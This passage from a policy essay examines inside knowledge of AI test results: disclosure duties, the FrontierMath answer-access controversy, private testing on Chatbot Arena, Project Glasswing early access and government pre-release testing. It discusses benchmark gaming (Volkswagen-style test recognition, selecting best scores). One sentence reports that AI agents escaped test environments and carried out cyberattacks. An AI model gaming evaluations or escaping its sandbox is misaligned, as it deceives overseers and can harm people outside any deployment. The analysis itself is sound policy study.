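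The software industry's usual rule is that whoever finds a flaw has a duty to report it. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) commits the company to reporting flaws it finds in other people's software. Under Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, the company aims to notify maintainers as soon as possible and publish details later. A duty to report is a better model for dangerous findings than a duty to abstain, although a warning does not guarantee a repair. By November 2, 2026, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws in open-source projects and knew of repairs to only 629 of them, about 12%.

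### Three differences from trading

A trade on inside information has a loser on the other side. By contrast, when Mozilla repaired Firefox, its users became safer, and the main losers were people who had hoped to attack them. Some other uses of inside knowledge hurt innocent people. For example, a transcription company may lose most of its business to a better model. But competition causes that harm, and the company would probably lose the business even if the developer had published all its test results beforehand. In an insider's trade, secrecy causes the harm, because the other party would not have agreed to the price if he had known what the insider knew.

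Trades also leave records, such as those the SEC used against Matthew Panuwat. An engineer who knows that a training method failed doesn't try it, and no record shows what she would have done otherwise. Courts face a similar problem when an employee who knows trade secrets joins a competitor. In *PepsiCo v. Redmond* (1995), a federal appeals court upheld an order that kept a former PepsiCo manager out of his new job at Quaker for several months, because he could hardly do it without relying on PepsiCo's plans. Courts in California, where several leading AI developers are based, reject this reasoning.

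Better records could at least establish what a company knew. For each software flaw, Anthropic publishes a hash, a short code computed from a description of the flaw. Nobody can work out the description from the hash, but once Anthropic reveals the description, anyone can check that the two match. The public list had 7,349 entries in early November. Its dates come from Anthropic's own records and may be earlier than the hashes, so they aren't independent proof of when the company learned of a flaw. Even a perfect list would not show whether the company had used its knowledge to design a product.

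The last difference is that developers run tests to act on the results. The FDA could review drugs without letting Cheng-Yi Liang trade on its files. But if a developer could not act on a safety test, it would have little reason to run one. It might even avoid testing, because it could plan freely as long as it did not know of a problem. The best reason to reject a general duty to abstain is that it could make AI less safe.

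### Rules that target particular uses

A rule can forbid some uses of inside knowledge and allow others, as insider trading law already does to some extent. In *Dirks v. SEC* (1983), a former insider told a securities analyst about a fraud at his old company so that the analyst would expose it. The Supreme Court held that an insider breaches his duty by passing on secrets only if he benefits personally. A similar distinction could protect a developer that warns software maintainers about a flaw.

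Some rules restrict the use of inside knowledge even where nobody trades a security. The Procurement Integrity Act, for example, protects competitions for federal contracts. Under the U.S. Code's *Prohibitions on disclosing and obtaining procurement information*, officials and people who advise the government on a purchase may not knowingly disclose bids, or the government's assessments of them, before it awards the contract. The Act also forbids anyone to knowingly obtain this information. Either act is a violation even if no bidder uses a rival's price to set its own.

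Documents make such cases easier to prove. In 2003 the US Air Force took about $1 billion in satellite launches away from Boeing after finding that the company had thousands of pages of Lockheed Martin's documents while the two companies were competing.

The rule for the US Patent and Trademark Office goes further. Its examiners read inventors' applications before the public can, so they have many chances to steal ideas. Under 35 U.S.C. § 4, reproduced in the USPTO's *Restrictions on Current and Former Office Employees Regarding Patent Matters*, staff cannot apply for a patent or acquire any interest in one, except by inheritance, while they work there and for a year afterward. If they apply later, their priority date, which helps decide who was first, cannot be earlier than the end of that year. An examiner who invents a bicycle lock in her garage cannot apply to patent it during that period,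 even if she has never seen an application about locks. This is hard on her, but it means nobody has to find out where her idea came from.

Scientists who review unpublished papers for journals have a duty much closer to a ban on using what they learn. COPE, which advises journals on ethics, tells reviewers in its *Ethical Guidelines for Peer Reviewers* (2017) not to use that information for their own or anyone else's advantage. It also tells them not to agree to review a paper just to see it, or if it is very similar to one they are preparing. A journal rule in UKRIO's *Case study 9 for trainers Peer review* forbids reviewers to use confidential information before the paper is published.

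Journals can catch only the most careless of the reviewers who misuse what they read. In 2016 the medical researcher Michael Dansinger revealed that a reviewer had recommended rejecting his team's paper and then published it as his own. Dansinger could prove it because the text was nearly the same. But a reviewer who reads about a failed experiment and cancels his own similar one would leave no evidence.

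These examples show that lawmakers can restrict the use of inside knowledge even when nobody trades on it, and that it is easier to police the transfer of information or ownership of an asset than what people do with an idea. But all three rules protect information that belongs to someone else. A bidder may use its own cost estimates, an inventor may exploit her own invention, and a scientist may build on her own unpublished results. The comparison therefore supports limits on evaluators who see a developer's secrets and on developers who see an evaluator's secrets, but gives little support for limiting what a developer does with tests of its own models.

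### FrontierMath and access to the answers

A developer that knows an evaluator's secret benchmark questions can misuse them by training its model on them or by choosing whichever version happens to answer them best. The score rises, but the model may be no better at anything else. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, compare this with Volkswagen, whose cars had software that recognized the official emissions test from signs such as steering wheel position. They suggest that Volkswagen might not have managed this if it had known less about the test.

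FrontierMath is a set of very difficult mathematics problems that Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, announced in November 2024. On December 20, OpenAI reported that its new model o3 had solved about 25% of the problems, up from a previous best of 2%. OpenAI's role in the benchmark became public that day, but its access to the answers did not become widely known until January 2025.

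Epoch AI explained in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems, and had access to the problems and solutions except for a set of 50 that Epoch AI was still finalizing. OpenAI would see the problems in that set but not the solutions. The contract had prevented Epoch AI from announcing OpenAI's involvement without permission. Epoch AI could have told the mathematicians who wrote the problems that an AI company was paying for them, but many did not know.

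In a forum discussion titled *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch AI acknowledged that it had only a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train models on the problems. An OpenAI employee denied that the company had used them to guide o3's development at all, and no public evidence contradicts him. When Epoch AI tested the released version of o3 in April 2025, it scored about 10%, lower than OpenAI had reported. This does not show that OpenAI had cheated, because the model, the computing power and the set of problems had all changed.

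The 50 problems with hidden solutions are a useful but fairly weak check. Suppose a model would solve 25% of any such problems without misuse, and Epoch AI compares its scores on 250 problems with known solutions and 50 with hidden ones. Chance alone would typically produce a gap of around 7 percentage points. Epoch AI would need a gap of about 13 points to have good evidence of misuse, so a developer could gain several points with little risk of detection.

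The case also shows why property is a poor basis for a rule about benchmarks. OpenAI owned the problems and was also tested on them, and it could not misappropriate its own property. Competitors without access to the problems had the best grounds for complaint, along with readers who took the score as an independent measurement. Epoch AI promised to tell future contributors about funding and access before they took part, and to disclose both publicly. These changes are sensible and address secrecy about the arrangement, but they would still let a sponsor see most of the answers.

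An evaluator can keep the answers to itself, but it usually has to run its questions through the developer's servers. Bucknall and colleagues point out that the developer could record the questions, and that an evaluator has no reliable way to verify a promise not to. They suggest that a trusted third party could oversee the test. That seems more promising than banning the developer from using the questions, because it would limit who sees them.

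### Private tests on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a public ranking of AI models based on users' votes. A user types a request, sees answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. The site turns these votes into scores using the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method for ranking competitors from head-to-head results. A model with a 50-point lead over another should win about 57% of their contests, and one with a 100-point lead should win about 64%.

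In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied data on 2 million of these contests and 243 models. They found that some developers had privately tested many versions of a model on the site and published only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions in the month before it released Llama 4, or 43 including the site's separate ranking for images. Google tested ten between January and March 2025, and academic laboratories tested none. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, a competitor that had submitted its own models, and they disclosed this interest.

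Picking the best of many scores inflates the result because each score is partly luck. The researchers tested this by submitting two identical copies of one of Cohere's models, which scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models ranked between them. A developer that published only the higher score would have looked better without improving its model. In a simulation, testing 20 versions raised the best score by about 50 points, although a summary elsewhere in the paper reports a gain of about 100 points from only ten.

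LMArena, which operates the site, rejected much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It pointed out that the simulated gain depended on how much variation the researchers had assumed between versions. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which would shrink to nothing as new votes came in. An 11-point gain would raise a model's chance of beating an equal model from 50% to less than 52%. LMArena also noted that the difference between the identical copies was within the normal margin of error, and that private testing was open to every developer under a policy that had been public since March 2024.

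LMArena is probably right that luck alone gives a small and temporary advantage, but new votes do not remove an advantage that comes from tuning a model to voters' tastes. The Decoder reports that LMArena also defended such tuning, writing that if private testing helps models suit millions of people's preferences, "that's a positive thing". This defense is reasonable if voters reward better answers, but less so if they reward answers that are merely longer or more flattering.

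Llama 4 is the best evidence that tuning can affect a model's ranking. A version of its Maverick model reached second place on LMArena in April 2025, but the version Meta had released to the public came 32nd when LMArena tested it. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena wrote that Meta "should have made it clearer" that the high-ranking version was customized to appeal to voters. Meta had labeled that version "experimental", but few readers of a ranking would have understood this to mean a different product.

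Singh and colleagues wanted the site to publish every private score permanently and to limit each developer to perhaps three private versions at a time. The site, now called Arena, has not gone that far. The April 2026 policy in its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* still lets developers test several versions privately and see the results. But Arena marks the score of a model tested before release as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. To get a ranking for a model it is about to release, a developer must also confirm in writing that the public will get the same model.

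The written confirmation is the more important change because outsiders can check it by comparing the two models. It also leaves developers free to learn from private tests. Publishing every private score would reduce the temptation to select the best one, but it might discourage developers from testing risky or unfinished versions.

### Misleading customers about known faults

The customers who chose Llama 4 because of its ranking might complain that Meta had misled them, which is different from complaining that it used inside knowledge. US law already covers this kind of deception. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a ban on unfair or deceptive business practices, which a company can break by advertising a product as safe while hiding a serious fault it knows about.

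Suppose a developer knows that its programming assistant occasionally deletes customers' files, but advertises it as reliable. The developer has deceived its customers even if it never uses the knowledge for anything else. A duty to abstain from using the knowledge would be the wrong remedy, because the developer should use it to repair the fault and should warn customers in the meantime. A developer that quietly uses its test results to build a better assistant has deceived nobody.

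In September 2026 the FTC confirmed that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies over possible risks to consumers. It had opened the inquiry that summer, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026). Curi (2026), in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, reports that the agency sent Anthropic and OpenAI 50 pages each of demands for documents about security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy. In late October it also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. The agency could compare the marketing with the incident records to check whether the companies told customers less than they knew. It does not appear to have accused either company of deception by early December.

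The law on deception is less useful when a developer uses a faulty model only internally, because there are no customers to mislead. The FTC's power over unfair practices might cover some of these cases. Both companies have reported that AI agents escaped from test environments and carried out cyberattacks, which can harm people who never bought anything from either company.

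## Publication and selective early access

People whom a developer's internal model could harm may not know that it exists. Publishing an AI test result removes the developer's advantage in knowing the result, but not its advantage in having the model. In securities markets, publication usually removes the insider's advantage entirely, because once a company announces a takeover bid, anyone can trade on the news.

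### The rule against selective disclosure

In the 1990s, many American companies hinted to favored analysts about their coming profits, and the analysts' clients could trade before the public heard the news. Under *Dirks*, prosecutors could rarely treat this as insider trading because it was hard to show that the executives had benefited personally. The SEC responded in 2000 with Regulation FD (Fair Disclosure).

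Under Regulation FD, a company that deliberately gives material nonpublic information to investment professionals, or to shareholders who are likely to trade on it, must give the public the same information at the same time. If an executive discloses such information by accident, the company must publish it promptly. The deadline is 24 hours after a senior official learns of the disclosure or the start of the next day's trading in New York, whichever is later.

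The rule exempts disclosures to people who owe the company a duty of trust, such as its lawyers and bankers, and to anyone who expressly agrees to keep the information confidential. It generally does not cover ordinary business conversations with customers and suppliers or briefings for journalists and government officials. It also does not apply to most foreign companies or to private companies that do not have to file regular reports with the SEC.

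A listed AI developer could therefore show an unreleased model to a bank that is its customer without telling its own shareholders. It could also brief an investor who signed a confidentiality agreement. Under the reasoning of the judge in Mark Cuban's case, that agreement alone would not stop the investor from trading. Because the rule concerns information about the disclosing company or its securities, it would probably not apply if the developer told a few investors about a flaw in another company's software.

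Some of these gaps are sensible. A company that had to publish whatever it told its lawyers would tell them less, and a developer that had to publish everything it showed outside evaluators might stop using them.

### Early access to official statistics

Government statistics are a closer precedent for early access to AI models, because governments have deliberately let some people see the figures early. In the UK, the Pre-release Access to Official Statistics Order 2008 allowed ministers and officials to see figures such as inflation and unemployment up to 24 hours before publication. The usual justification was that ministers needed time to prepare for journalists' questions. Recipients had to keep the figures secret, and statisticians could grant access only if they thought the public benefit outweighed the damage to public trust.

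In June 2017 John Pullinger, the UK's National Statistician, decided that the benefit of giving ministers early access to statistics no longer outweighed the damage. On July 1 the Office for National Statistics (ONS) stopped giving them early access to its own figures. The order still lets other departments give early access to theirs.

The US also allows some early access. Under a 1985 directive from the White House budget office, agencies could send important economic figures to the president through the Council of Economic Advisers before releasing them. Executive-branch staff could not comment publicly until an hour after the release. Reporters could prepare their stories in a locked room, cut off from outside communication until the embargo ended. But an official can hint at the figures without revealing them. On June 1, 2018, President Trump tweeted that he was looking forward to seeing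 the employment figures, 69 minutes before the Labor Department published them. Bond yields rose soon after the tweet, and the figures turned out to be good.

Alexander Kurov and three co-authors looked for signs of leaks in *Price Drift Before U.S. Macroeconomic News*, a 2016 working paper. Using data from 2008 to early 2014, they measured how far each published figure differed from economists' forecasts, then checked whether the prices of stock-index and government-bond futures had moved in the matching direction before the release. Prices drifted this way before seven of the 21 kinds of announcement that regularly moved markets. The drift typically began about 30 minutes before the release and accounted for about half of the total price change.

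This doesn't prove that anyone leaked the figures, because a trader with better data may forecast better than the economists do. Kurov and his co-authors thought that leaks and good forecasting probably both contributed. Several of the seven announcements came from private organizations that the federal release rules do not cover, such as the National Association of Realtors.

The British reform allowed a better test. In *Drift Begone!* (2022), Kurov, Alessio Sancetta and Marketa Halova Wolfe compared price movements before UK announcements in the years when officials had early access with those after July 2017. Prices had tended to move in the right direction before publication, and this drift disappeared after the reform. Leaks are a more likely explanation than a sudden decline in traders' forecasting skill. However, this was a single reform, other things may have changed around the same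 time, and prices cannot show who leaked.

A private organization can also sell early access. Until July 2013, the news company Thomson Reuters distributed the University of Michigan's survey of consumer confidence to its subscribers at 9:55 a.m., five minutes before the public got it. Some high-speed traders paid extra to receive it two seconds before other subscribers. Thomson Reuters suspended the two-second service under pressure from New York's attorney general. In *Early Peek Advantage?* (2017), Grace Xing Hu, Jun Pan and Jiang Wang found that prices mostly adjusted within about a fifth of a second of the earliest release, so even ordinary subscribers were too late to profit.

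The owner of the survey results had agreed to the sale, so nobody had stolen them. A developer that sells early access to a model is in much the same position. But the high-speed traders used their two seconds only to trade before other people, while a hospital could use early access to a model to repair its software. Early access to AI is therefore better justified than early access to statistics, but being left out can also do more harm.

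### Why publishing an AI result may not help

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) argued that developers should test their models for dangerous abilities and report the results to outsiders so that they could prepare. It also recognized that this work could cause harm, because news of a dangerous ability might interest people who want to misuse it and encourage competitors to develop it too.

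Anthropic faced this problem when it announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026. It described a few flaws that software maintainers had already repaired. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it. Another had been in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, for 16 years, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times.

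Withholding details of individual flaws until maintainers fix them works fairly well, but a developer cannot easily withhold the general finding. Anyone who read the announcement learned that a model could find serious flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Attackers learned that such flaws existed, and other developers learned that they could probably build a similar model.

Most defenders, meanwhile, could do little with the news. An investor who reads about a takeover can trade within seconds. A hospital that read about Mythos Preview could conclude, as Anthropic's partners could, that its software probably contained undiscovered flaws, but unlike the partners, it couldn't use the model to find those flaws.

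### Project Glasswing

Anthropic's solution was Project Glasswing, which gave selected organizations access to Mythos Preview for defensive work. The 11 outside launch partners were Apple, Google, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business, the chipmakers Nvidia and Broadcom, the network equipment maker Cisco, the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Many partners had used the model for several weeks before the announcement, so their staff knew early about news that would move share prices.

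Anthropic argued that similar abilities would soon spread, possibly to people who would not use them safely, and that defenders needed a "head start" in finding and fixing flaws. It chose the partners because their systems make up a large share of what attackers could target. This is a good reason to start with them, because if Microsoft or the Linux Foundation repairs a flaw, everyone who installs the update is safer, including organizations that never get the model. But these updates do not fix flaws in an organization's own custom software.

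In June, Anthropic added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries to the program, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). This brought the total to roughly 200, more than the 150 that TechSpot reported. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on any one of most of these partners could affect more than 100 million people. It also acknowledged that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers would probably need access to the most advanced cybersecurity tools.

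#### Banks and the Federal Reserve

On the day of the announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, privately warned the heads of five large banks about the model. Notice & Comment's *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings* reports that the meeting produced no written record or public statement. They had also invited the head of a sixth bank, JPMorgan, who could not attend. JPMorgan was the only bank that Anthropic named as a launch partner, though some of the other five may have been unnamed partners.

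A warning without access to the model is somewhat useful, since a bank can hire more security staff or install updates faster. But other banks had not heard the warning directly, and many wanted the model itself. Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, said banks "of all sizes" had expressed concern about access, according to GARP (2026), a risk managers' association. Semafor reported the week after the meeting that the Treasury was also seeking access.

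The Federal Reserve itself had no access for at least three months after the meeting, CNBC reported in *The Fed rang the alarm about Anthropic's Mythos AI* (2026). Kevin Warsh, Powell's successor, told the Senate on July 15 that he was still asking for access. "We are not the deciders as to who has access," he said. CNBC could not establish whether the Fed got the model later, and it does not appear to have learned why the Fed had to wait. The government interrupted access to a newer version, Mythos 5, in June, so Anthropic may not have been responsible for the whole delay.

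How much a three-month delay matters depends on when attackers get a similar model. Suppose two institutions each have 160 flaws that the model could find, and can repair ten a week. One gets the model immediately and finishes in week 16, while the other gets it 13 weeks later and finishes in week 29. In June, Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have comparable models within six to 12 months. If attackers get one after 26 weeks, the second institution still has 30 unrepaired flaws. If they get one after a year, the delay does it no harm unless someone finds the flaws by other means.

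#### The case for a short list

Each additional recipient creates another way for the model to reach the wrong people. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that a few people in a private online chat group gained access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it, partly because one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor.

If each organization with access has a 0.5% chance of letting in an outsider, the chance of at least one failure is about 22% with 50 organizations and 63% with 200, and failure is almost certain with several thousand. Very wide access is therefore safe only if the model has reliable safeguards of its own. Anthropic said in June that, to its knowledge, no developer had yet built safeguards strong enough. That was a reasonable argument for limiting access to a small number of organizations, but not for choosing any particular ones.

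### Which government tests first

By the summer, the US government had a large say in who got early access. In June it asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 at first only to a small group of government-approved partners, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic then needed government approval for their partner lists, although the White House called the arrangement voluntary.

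Foreign governments had reason to worry about this. In May, European governments were seeking access to models like Mythos for their own security tests, according to Axios' *AI executive action stalled by infighting* (2026). When the US blocked foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, Britain asked for an exemption, and City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* reported that the White House was about to refuse. The US lifted the restrictions at the end of that month.

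In September, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to the UK's AI Security Institute. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that this was the first time the company had bypassed the institute. Politico then reported on September 24 that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the institute until the US had tested them. In *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), a senior American official says the aim was to secure US systems before sharing the models with partners, and also gives a simpler reason: "Because they're American companies".

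The administration soon reversed the request, according to an October 11 Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

A short American head start might do Britain little harm if the model stayed unreleased in the meantime. But if British testers receive a model only after its release, they cannot persuade the developer to fix problems before then. With earlier access, they might also have found something the Americans missed. The US government could fairly claim priority in protecting its own systems, but that justifies giving American defenders early access, not withholding the model from foreign testers who have agreed to protect it.

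### What developers must publish or report

Three sets of rules require developers to disclose some of what they know. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, whose text is largely the same, takes effect in January 2027. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI binds only the companies that sign it, but other developers must show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) compares how the three treat models that developers use internally.

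| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the public sees | A safety framework, and a report on each new frontier model by the time of its release | Much the same | Summaries, where they are needed to reduce serious risks |
| What regulators see | Summaries of risks from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule | Much the same | A full report on the model, normally by the time of its release |
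| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours | Two to 15 days, depending on severity |

The two state laws let developers redact what they publish to protect trade secrets and security. They also require a developer to follow its own safety plan, but Delaney and colleagues point out that the laws set no minimum standard for the plan. A developer could therefore comply while promising fairly little.

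SB 53 requires a developer to publish a report on a model by the time it releases the model, but giving outsiders access mainly to develop or evaluate the model does not count as release. Partners could therefore test a model for weeks before the public learned anything about it.

Quarterly reports to regulators do not fully solve this problem. Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview for 42 days before the announcement. If a developer reports every 90 days and starts using a new model at a random point between reports, the chance that a report falls within the first 42 days of use is about 47%. Otherwise, the regulator would learn about the model no earlier than the public, unless the developer told it voluntarily.

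### Models that developers use only internally

The period of internal use varies widely. Delaney and colleagues report that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before releasing it, while METR had access to GPT-5 for only three weeks before its release. They also warn that developers may become reluctant to release models that speed up AI research, because release would help competitors. A rule that depended only on release would then never apply to some of the most important models.

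One proposal would have developers write a report whenever they start using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally, explaining why this is safe. They could publish a summary of most of the report. But the part on employees who might steal or misuse the model should go to regulators in a confidential annex, because describing the defenses could help such an employee get around them.

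Charnock and colleagues propose that developers disclose what a model does inside the company, how long it works without human supervision, and how much of the computing power for running models goes to internal ones. Developers would also report scores on a few benchmarks after each major internal update or every 90 days, whichever came first. The public would get general summaries, while auditors and regulators would get the sensitive details.

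Competitors would read the summaries too. Charnock and colleagues accept that other developers could speed up if they learned that a competitor had moved a large amount of computing power to internal work. They suggest publishing less precise figures, or giving some information to regulators first and to the public after a short delay. This would help, but a summary too vague to be useful to competitors would probably not be much use to the public either.

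Confidential reports also create new insiders. An official who reads that a developer has a much better model could bet on the model's release or trade shares in companies the model might hurt. The STOCK Act would cover a federal official but not a California state employee, so prosecutors would have to charge the state employee under the ordinary misappropriation theory or state law. A reporting law should therefore limit who may read the reports and forbid those readers to trade on the contents.

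### Matching the remedy to the unfairness

Investors who trade against insiders mainly need prompt publication. A short summary would usually be enough, since they need to know that a model exists and roughly what it can do, not how to reproduce its attacks. Developers could also announce release dates in advance, as statistics agencies do, so that insiders would gain little from betting on the dates. But a fixed date makes it more awkward to delay a model after a worrying test. Insiders should not trade until the information is public.

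Publication alone is a poor remedy for organizations that a new model puts at risk, and it may make things worse. They need access to the model, or at least someone with access who will check their software. The second option means fewer recipients, and it is more practical for a small hospital, which may have nobody able to use the model well. But it depends on flaws being repaired as fast as they are found, and by May, Anthropic thought that checking and repairing flaws had become slower than finding them.

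Confidential reporting is most useful when the danger comes from a model that outsiders cannot use. Wider access would increase the risk, and immediate publication might help thieves or competitors, but a regulator informed in confidence could still ask questions or demand better safeguards. Publication after a delay would let the public judge whether the regulator had done its job. A fixed deadline would be better than letting the developer choose the date, with extensions only for details that would still help an attacker.

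Competing AI developers have a weaker claim, because a company may normally keep the benefits of technology it has built. A small security company has a stronger one, because it must compete with CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which both received Mythos Preview at the start. By choosing those two companies as partners, Anthropic may have given them an advantage in a market where it was supposed to be helping defenders generally.

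Wider access under published criteria would answer that complaint better than a report on what the favored companies had learned. In October, Anthropic opened an expanded program with three access levels that security teams can apply for. A small company can now ask for the same tools as its larger competitors, although Anthropic still decides whether it qualifies.

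## Advance knowledge of government decisions on AI

When a developer learns what a government plans to do about AI, its position is closer to an official's than when it learns something by testing its own model. The developer paid for the tests, but information about the government's plans belongs to public institutions. The main difference from an official's position is that the government has usually chosen to tell the developer.

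### The executive order of June 2026

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring how well AI models can attack computer systems, with a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and code-breaking, decides which models qualify. Within the same 60 days, agencies also had to set up a voluntary framework that lets developers ask whether a model is covered, give the government access to it, and help choose the "trusted partners" that will get it early.

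The text allows the government access to a model for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release it to those partners. News reports often incorrectly describe this as 30 days before public release. If partners used a model for six weeks before its public release, government testers could know about it roughly ten weeks before the public.

The order calls for appropriate terms on confidentiality, insider risk, intellectual property and nondisclosure. These terms protect a developer's secrets while the government has its model. The order does not mention trading or conflicts of interest, or limit what a company may do with what it learns from the government. The STOCK Act and federal ethics rules set such limits for federal employees but not for company staff. The framework may contain such limits, but outsiders cannot check.

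On August 3 an official confirmed that the framework was final, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The next day, Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would get the details. The White House had still not published the framework on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. A month later, the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) found no public criteria for choosing trusted partners. It also objected that the NSA both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside the government can catch its mistakes.

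### What participating companies know

Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic went to Washington on August 4 to review the White House's framework for evaluating AI models, according to Forlini (2026), *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. The AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* says Google also knows the details. Forlini's sources said various smaller companies also attended, while The Next Web's *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret* (2026), relying on Semafor, reports that the White House largely left out smaller and open-source developers. Both accounts could be accurate if the White House invited only a few small companies.

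The Cato Institute (2026) complained that outsiders would not know which companies the framework covers, how the government evaluates models or who the trusted partners are. A company can benefit from this knowledge without trading on it. Suppose two developers each finish a model on September 1, and both want a government review before release. One attended the August meeting and has already signed the necessary agreements, so it can give the model to its partners on October 1. The other spends three weeks learning how the process works and is not ready until October 22. Some customers will choose the first company's model because it is available sooner, even if the second company's is just as good.

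The second developer could skip the review, because the order rules out mandatory licensing. But Forlini notes that in June the government used export controls to take two of Anthropic's models effectively off the market. A developer might reasonably doubt that skipping a voluntary review would be safe. In *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, Nolan (2026) reports that critics worry the government is quietly choosing who gets a head start.

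Some of what participants learn could also be valuable to investors. A developer that helps select trusted partners will know which security companies are about to get an advanced model. The order also sets up a clearinghouse in which agencies, AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure coordinate the search for software flaws. Its members may learn of an unrepaired flaw in a listed company's product. The NSA may also share its assessments with "AI developers and researchers as appropriate", which does not clearly stop one developer from seeing an assessment of another's model. The confidentiality terms might prevent this, but the framework that contains them is unpublished.

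The SEC's Regulation FD would not help investors when a government briefs companies, because the rule applies only to what companies disclose about themselves.

### What government testers know

The government learns at least as much about the companies. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing unit, already worked with OpenAI and Anthropic. In May it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). A federal tester may therefore be able to compare unreleased models from five competitors, which no developer's employee can do. The tester could use that comparison to bet on which company will lead a public ranking next month.

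Testers also see versions of models that the public does not. In July, CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute tested Kimi K3, a Chinese model, against American ones. They turned off the American models' safeguards to measure the most those models could do, according to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In a simulated attack on a company's network, the best American models completed an average of 28.5 of 32 steps, compared with 17 for Kimi K3. Customers using the public versions could not easily have found this out.

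Publication would reduce the testers' advantage, but the government has restricted it. On June 9 the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while agencies carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarizes the Journal's story, says internal testing would continue. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked the White House to let CAISI publish its research where possible (Budd, 2026). In August a House Democrat asked why officials had blocked the reports and why CAISI had removed documents about its testing agreements with companies (Khanna, 2026).

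The pause was partial. NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, lists reports on three Chinese models since June but none devoted to an American model. That may not be much of a change, since CAISI seems to have published few such reports before the pause. CAISI is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and on the page with that title, NIST still gives it the job of leading unclassified evaluations of both American and foreign systems.

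Even when the government publishes a report, insiders know the result first. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) shows that CAISI finished testing the Chinese model on July 8 and released its findings on July 17. The insiders' advantage was fairly small, because anyone had been able to download and test the model since June 16. Outsiders cannot test an unreleased American model themselves, and the government may never publish its results.

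### The Medicare leak

A federal tester who sold such results would be guilty of theft from the government only if the results counted as property. A case about Medicare, the US health insurance program for older people, suggests that many of them do not.

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) set the rates at which Medicare pays for treatments, and a lower rate can hurt the companies that provide them. *USA v. Blaszczak* (2022), a decision of the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, describes how investors learned of some changes early. Between 2009 and 2014, CMS employee Christopher Worrall told David Blaszczak, who had worked at CMS before becoming a consultant to hedge funds, about the content and timing of planned changes. Blaszczak passed the information to partners at one of these funds, Deerfield, including Theodore Huber and Robert Olan.

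Deerfield then bet against the shares of companies that the lower rates would hurt. Prosecutors said Huber and Olan made $7 million from such trades, Stempel reported for Reuters in 2023. A second hedge fund also profited from Blaszczak's information.

Prosecutors charged the four men with ordinary insider trading under section 10(b), the law at issue in *Chiarella* and *O'Hagan*. They also charged them with wire fraud, conversion (here, wrongfully taking government property), and a newer form of securities fraud. In 2018 the jury acquitted all four of the section 10(b) charges but convicted each on some of the others. This was probably because section 10(b) requires proof that the leaker benefited personally, which the trial judge had not required for the other charges.

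The men appealed, arguing that a planned payment rate is not property. In December 2019 the Second Circuit disagreed by two votes to one. It held that CMS had a right to keep the information to itself and an economic interest in doing so, because the agency had spent time and money producing it and keeping it secret.

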